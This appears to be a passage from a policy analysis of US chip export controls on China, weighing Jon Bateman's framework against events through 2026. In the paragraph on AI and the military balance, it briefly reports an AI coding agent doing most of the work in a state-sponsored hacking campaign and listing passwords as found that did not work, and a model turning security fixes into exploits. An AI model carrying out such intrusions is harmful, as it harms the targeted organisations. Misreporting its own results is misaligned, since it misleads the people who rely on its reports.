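The bureau was more lenient than Bateman about sharing technical knowledge with foreign employees in the United States, which can count as an export under US law. Bateman thought it sensible in principle to control such sharing to protect the most valuable chip secrets, although he found the benefits and drawbacks hard to judge. The bureau exempted it from the new licence requirement for advanced chips. This made it easier for American companies to employ Chinese engineers, which suited Bateman's larger aim of attracting talent.

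### Security reasons and economic effects

The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems and monitor its citizens. Bateman's procedure starts from classified planning scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether officials followed a similar one. But the published reasons are much broader than his standard. They include military logistics, which almost any improvement in computing could help.

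Officials also described the scale of the change in different ways. The bureau called the rules "targeted updates" in its press release, while Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* reports that senior officials hailed them as a paradigm shift. Both descriptions have some basis, because the product thresholds are specific, but the rules ended the practice of selling advanced chips to Chinese companies while trying to keep those chips from the Chinese military.

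Bateman was not well placed to object to the official focus on security, since he had recommended that focus even for controls with economic motives. He made a stronger objection soon after the rules appeared, arguing that security reasons should still be in proportion to the economic harm.

### Acting before allies agreed

The bureau described its new control on advanced chips as "unilateral" and promised to replace it if an international export control group adopted one. The bureau also said the department had "briefed and consulted with close allies and partners". Bateman wrote in October that consultation with other countries and companies had been limited. Both accounts can be true, because a government can consult its allies without waiting for them to agree.

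The lack of agreement mattered most for chipmaking tools. The United States used the foreign direct product rule to cover advanced chips made abroad, but Sheehan notes that its ban on American tools did not extend to foreign-made ones, so companies in the Netherlands and Japan could keep selling theirs. Sheehan expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to see the matter differently from Washington, because smaller countries depend more on trade with China and do not see themselves as competing to be the dominant superpower. He also thought foreign companies might remove American parts from their products to escape US control. Something similar had happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and the US share of the export market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later.

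Bateman had given the same warning about lost business. But delay also had a drawback, because Chinese companies expected more controls and were buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed at the time. The Netherlands and Japan later joined the controls. Klyman, an analyst, told Fortune (2023) that this was an extraordinary success that outside analysts had not expected. Their decision to join weakens the case for waiting until allies agree, although American companies bore the risk that the allies would refuse.

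### Where would the controls stop?

Bateman wanted limits that companies and foreign governments could plan around. The October thresholds provided such limits for individual products and were much more precise than his own test for strategic industries.

The limits were not firm, however. The bureau asked the public whether to broaden the chip controls. It also gave itself the power to tell a particular company that a sale needs a licence for supercomputer or chipmaking reasons. If necessary, it could do this orally and send written notice within two working days. Before the October rules came out, it had used private letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales. Bateman had warned of the chilling effect of such private decisions.

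Sullivan's new aim of maximising the US lead made it harder to decide where the controls should stop. Officials can measure a lead of two generations and decide that it is enough, but a lead can always be larger. If the thresholds stay the same while chips improve, the rules will cover a larger share of the market every year. The government could raise the thresholds, but that would reduce the lead.

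Sullivan's reasoning also applied beyond chips. Foreign Affairs (2023) quotes him as saying in October 2022 that the "small yard" had to contain "chokepoints for foundational technologies". In his September speech, he had said that computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies would matter most in the coming decade, and he called leadership in each a national security imperative. Sullivan did not propose equally strict controls on all three, but Bateman had particular reason to worry about clean energy because he was wary of shutting out Chinese products in that field.

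### Bateman's objection and the case for the controls

Bateman assessed the controls that October in a *Foreign Policy* article, "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China". Geopolitical Economy's *US waging 'unilateral' economic and tech war to halt China's rise*, which strongly opposes the controls, quotes it at length. Bateman wrote that restrictionists "have won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration" and that centrists had lost. He considered Biden's measures more systematic than Trump's, but thought they showed a determination to hold China back "at a broad and fundamental level". He argued that the main damage would be economic, "on a scale well out of proportion to Washington's cited military and intelligence ...". He expected the same thinking to lead to much wider decoupling.

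Whether the harm was disproportionate depends partly on how soon AI will matter in war. Bateman expected that to take a long time, so he weighed a large, immediate economic cost against a distant military benefit. Someone who expected AI warfare sooner, as Schmidt did, could accept Bateman's estimate of the economic damage and still think the controls worthwhile.

Allen defends the controls by arguing that narrower ones had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the chips, and the university used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. Allen argues that China's military-civil fusion strategy ties Chinese companies so closely to the armed forces that the United States can't effectively restrict one without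 the other. The bureau defended its rule on US persons with a similar argument, that the strategy makes it harder to tell which goods are for military use.

This answers Bateman's objection to the breadth of the rules better for AI chips than for factories. The Intel case shows that a ban on military buyers can fail when civilian companies may still buy the same product, but not that officials had to set the threshold for factories at a level China had already reached. Allen describes the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", although he also calls it targeted, denies that its purpose was to push China into a recession, and says it was "not a policy of decoupling (yet)".

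Other critics worried more about leverage than proportion. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve their products by working together. Sheehan explains that as long as Chinese companies could use better foreign partners, they had little reason to work with one another, and China stayed dependent on technology that the United States could later withhold. CNAS (2023) argued that preserving this dependence would be better and that key parts of the new policy were likely to backfire. The administration was betting that China could not build its own complete chip industry without American tools, components and engineers. Sheehan expected the controls to severely damage China's industry for one to three years, but he thought the outcome after a decade was deeply uncertain.

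Bateman's claim that the restrictionists had won may also overstate how settled the matter was. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, recalls in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that he and Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, "argued all the time". They agreed that the United States should constrain China. According to that account, officials mainly disagreed over whether to use broad restrictions or targeted ones that left industry more flexibility. This is similar to the disagreement between Bateman's restrictionists and centrists.

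In his talk on 20 December, Bateman also gave the administration credit for investing in America's own technology through laws such as the CHIPS Act. According to NSI, he said the government had done much more to strengthen that technology in 2022 than ever before, while also greatly intensifying its controls. He described the result as a reduction in interdependence, not a "technological divorce". He still thought the government needed a cohesive strategy, with specific goals for specific Chinese threats. By contrast, Rhodium Group's *Running Target* described a more coherent strategy taking shape, but warned that it might lead to more extreme regulation.

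## Which of the report's forecasts and warnings have been borne out?

Bateman's strategy depends on forecasts about how AI would develop and how China and American politicians would respond to technology controls. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to judge several of these forecasts. The effect of the controls is often harder to judge, because tariffs, smuggling and China's existing plans also affected the outcomes.

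### Short leads in AI

Bateman expected any lead in AI software to be brief, because rivals could easily copy the methods. The best Chinese models have stayed close behind the best American ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

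Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be a better guide to ordinary use. All these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Companies in both countries may also have stronger models they have not released.

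Even ten months is short compared with the life of a 5G network, and Bateman was right that rivals soon match any particular model. But American companies have stayed ahead by releasing better ones. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it outscored three leading American models on one index and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Within six weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 had advanced the frontier again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the gap "resets every release cycle".

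Bateman underestimated China in one respect, since it now leads in open-weight models generally and not just in a few narrow areas. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

Bateman made an exception for chips, and a shortage of computing power does seem to limit Chinese companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its capacity. Popular services anywhere can run short of capacity, so this episode alone doesn't show that export controls were responsible. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing a model's weights lets other organisations run it on their own machines, so the model can spread further than its developer's capacity would allow.

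Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms can use, unless controls become much tighter. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia in AI chips.

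The small gap between models is weak evidence that this difference in computing power hardly matters, because Chinese developers have also used American chips. Until November 2026 they could rent them in overseas data centres, and *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. It is therefore still unknown how far Chinese labs would fall behind if the controls worked as intended.

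### AI and the military balance

Bateman wrote that AI would probably need "many years or even decades" to become a key factor in the military balance between the United States and China. It is too early to judge this forecast, because most of that period still lies ahead and the two countries have not fought the war over Taiwan that he used as his test.

AI has mattered sooner in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions. The attackers broke into a small number of the targets. Some of the passwords that Claude listed as found did not work.

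Chinese models have become useful for this kind of work too. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

These cases weaken Bateman's forecast less than they might seem to. His framework treats espionage as a separate objective, and stealing companies' data is very different from winning a battle. The 2025 attackers also used an American model over the internet, which no restriction on chip exports to China would have prevented. But armed forces depend on networks for supplies and communications, so cheaper and faster hacking could affect a war well before AI directs the fighting.

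The use of AI to build better AI is the larger challenge to his forecast. Rhodium Group writes that models cannot yet develop their successors without human help but may be getting close. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the first country to reach this point could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has only a limited time to use its advantage in computing power. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect it to be just another step in AI's normal development.

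If Anthropic is right, the contest may be shorter than Bateman expected, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Schmidt, who disagreed with Bateman on this point in 2022, has a stronger case now than he did then, but the question isn't settled.

### Retaliation

Bateman's warning about Chinese retaliation has proved accurate, including about the materials involved. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and other electronics.

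In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them. This supports Bateman's view of what China could do, but it was a response to President Trump's tariffs and does not show that technology controls provoked it. The link to technology controls was closer in the autumn, when China announced much wider restrictions ten days after the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed organisations. The restrictions would have covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. America's own 25 percent rule uses the same method. Chinese officials must have prepared such detailed rules well before the American announcement, which probably affected their timing more than their content.

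China has also considered restricting exports of its AI. In July 2026, Trivium China, a consultancy, discussed reports that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese companies release model weights. In October the government proposed limits on technology exports, including AI. Trivium says Beijing is trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risks and its ability to control them. Those concerns might lead Beijing to restrict exports even if the United States had no controls.

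Bateman expected retaliation to set off a spiral, and for a few weeks in October 2025 one seemed to have begun. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which the United States suspended its affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls on rare earths. Both governments retreated because the threatened harm had become too great. Bateman had allowed for this outcome when he wrote about mutual deterrence, but he gave more weight to the danger of a spiral.

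### Self-reliance

China wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 export controls; its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from one another. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a relatively recent shift in AI policy too. Earlier official documents called for international cooperation, but in April 2025 Xi urged the country to build an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem of hardware and software.

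This priority was clearest after the United States loosened its controls. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to selected Chinese customers, but Beijing then blocked the imports, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China* (2026). Beijing would have accepted the chips if it had only wanted the best ones available.

The results are mixed. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology Bateman wanted to keep out of China. SMIC used older machines, which make such chips more slowly and at greater cost. In CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, McGuire discusses reports of a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip when Reuters described it in December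 2025.

Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 show how much depends on Chinese production. In one scenario the United States takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. In the other it stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures compare the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese firms:

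| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, and much further ahead if Chinese production grows slowly. But Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. If they are right, strict controls could shift the outcome from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and the United States would be five times ahead in either case. The case for strict controls over this period therefore depends on how much they would speed up Chinese production. Bateman asks regulators to consider this effect, but his framework gives them no way to estimate it.

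### A ratchet that can turn back

Bateman warned that controls on China were easy to impose and hard to lift. The policy on Nvidia's chips has moved in both directions:

| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed, which the A800 had been designed to pass | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
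| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the H200 to selected customers | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

The loosening in December 2025 was substantial. The H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score under the October 2022 formula is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the original threshold of 4,800. The US government still blocked Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips (Reynolds and Modrich, *AI Chips, Global Supply Chains and Tech Policy*, 2025).

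Bateman thought a president who relaxed a control would look weak, but this was less of a risk for Trump than for Biden. Bateman also expected companies that lost business in China to lose political influence. Nvidia instead grew rich from sales elsewhere and kept lobbying. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department.

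The restrictions on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, show that pressure to tighten controls persisted. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The rule also requires licences for five countries with a high risk of smuggling and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The government issued it soon after leaks about Megaspeed and Huang's relationship with one of its executives caused a scandal. Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. The scandal may explain the timing, but chip rental had been a known gap in the controls for years.

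Controls that do not single out China seem easier to lift. On 12 June 2026, the government restricted exports of Anthropic's two most capable models, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR). Officials had never before treated a frontier AI model itself as a controlled item. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) describes how they acted through a private letter and how one of the models, Claude Fable 5, went offline within days of its release. The government later withdrew the restriction. Because it had cut off allies such as Canada as well as China, the withdrawal was hard to portray as a concession to Beijing.

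### Controls as bargaining chips

Trump's officials openly used chip controls in trade talks. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had tied H20 chip sales to a deal to restore supplies of rare earth magnets. That month the government also lifted a recent restriction on chip-design software for China as part of the deal.

Bateman would allow such bargains only for a handful of top priorities. Access to rare earths may qualify, since shortages had already interrupted car production in the United States. But American negotiators were trying to recover supplies they had a few months earlier, before China cut them in response to American tariffs. They used technology controls to repair damage from a trade dispute, which is close to the entanglement Bateman wanted to prevent.

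The US government also took a share of the revenue from the chips it licensed. This weakened its claim that the restrictions existed purely for national security, just as Bateman thought the ZTE case had damaged US credibility. China's refusal of the H200 also suggests that a control is worth little in negotiations once the other side no longer wants the product. China's desire for self-reliance would probably have reduced the H200's bargaining value in any case.

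### Investment at home

Bateman put domestic investment ahead of restrictions. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $52 billion, including $39 billion meant for chip factories, and added tax credits. By early 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC was making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona. TSMC had announced that factory in 2020, before the law passed, so the law was not solely responsible for it, though a $6.6 billion grant supported its expansion. The Trump administration has changed the terms of some of the aid, and in August 2025 it converted Intel's remaining grants into a government stake of about 10 percent in the company.

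Research funding has fared worse. The 2022 law authorised $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion. Trump then requested $3.9 billion for 2026, and Congress approved $8.75 billion, roughly half of what the law had authorised for that year. Bateman had warned that a failure to invest would waste the time gained by controls. For research, at least, that has largely happened, so his claim that investment would achieve more than restriction has not been properly tested.

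*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), written after four years of chip controls, takes almost the same position as Bateman. It argues that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the government should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation.

Restrictionists can reply that the government has never enforced its controls well enough to find out what they could achieve. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" while it claims to want to win the AI race. Rhodium Group's projections give this reply some support, because they show that strict enforcement could double the American advantage in computing power, from six to twelve times, in 2027.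 New laboratories and training programmes could not have a comparable effect in a year. By 2030, however, the growth of China's own chip production is the most important factor in the strict scenario, and American investment would have had some time to produce results.

### Bateman's recent work

Bateman now co-leads the Carnegie Endowment's technology programme and hosts its podcast *The World Unpacked*, according to the Endowment's *Jon Bateman*. His recent work on AI includes *Trust but Verify*, a report with Scott Singer, Michael Chen and others on putting policy for the most advanced AI models into practice in California and beyond.
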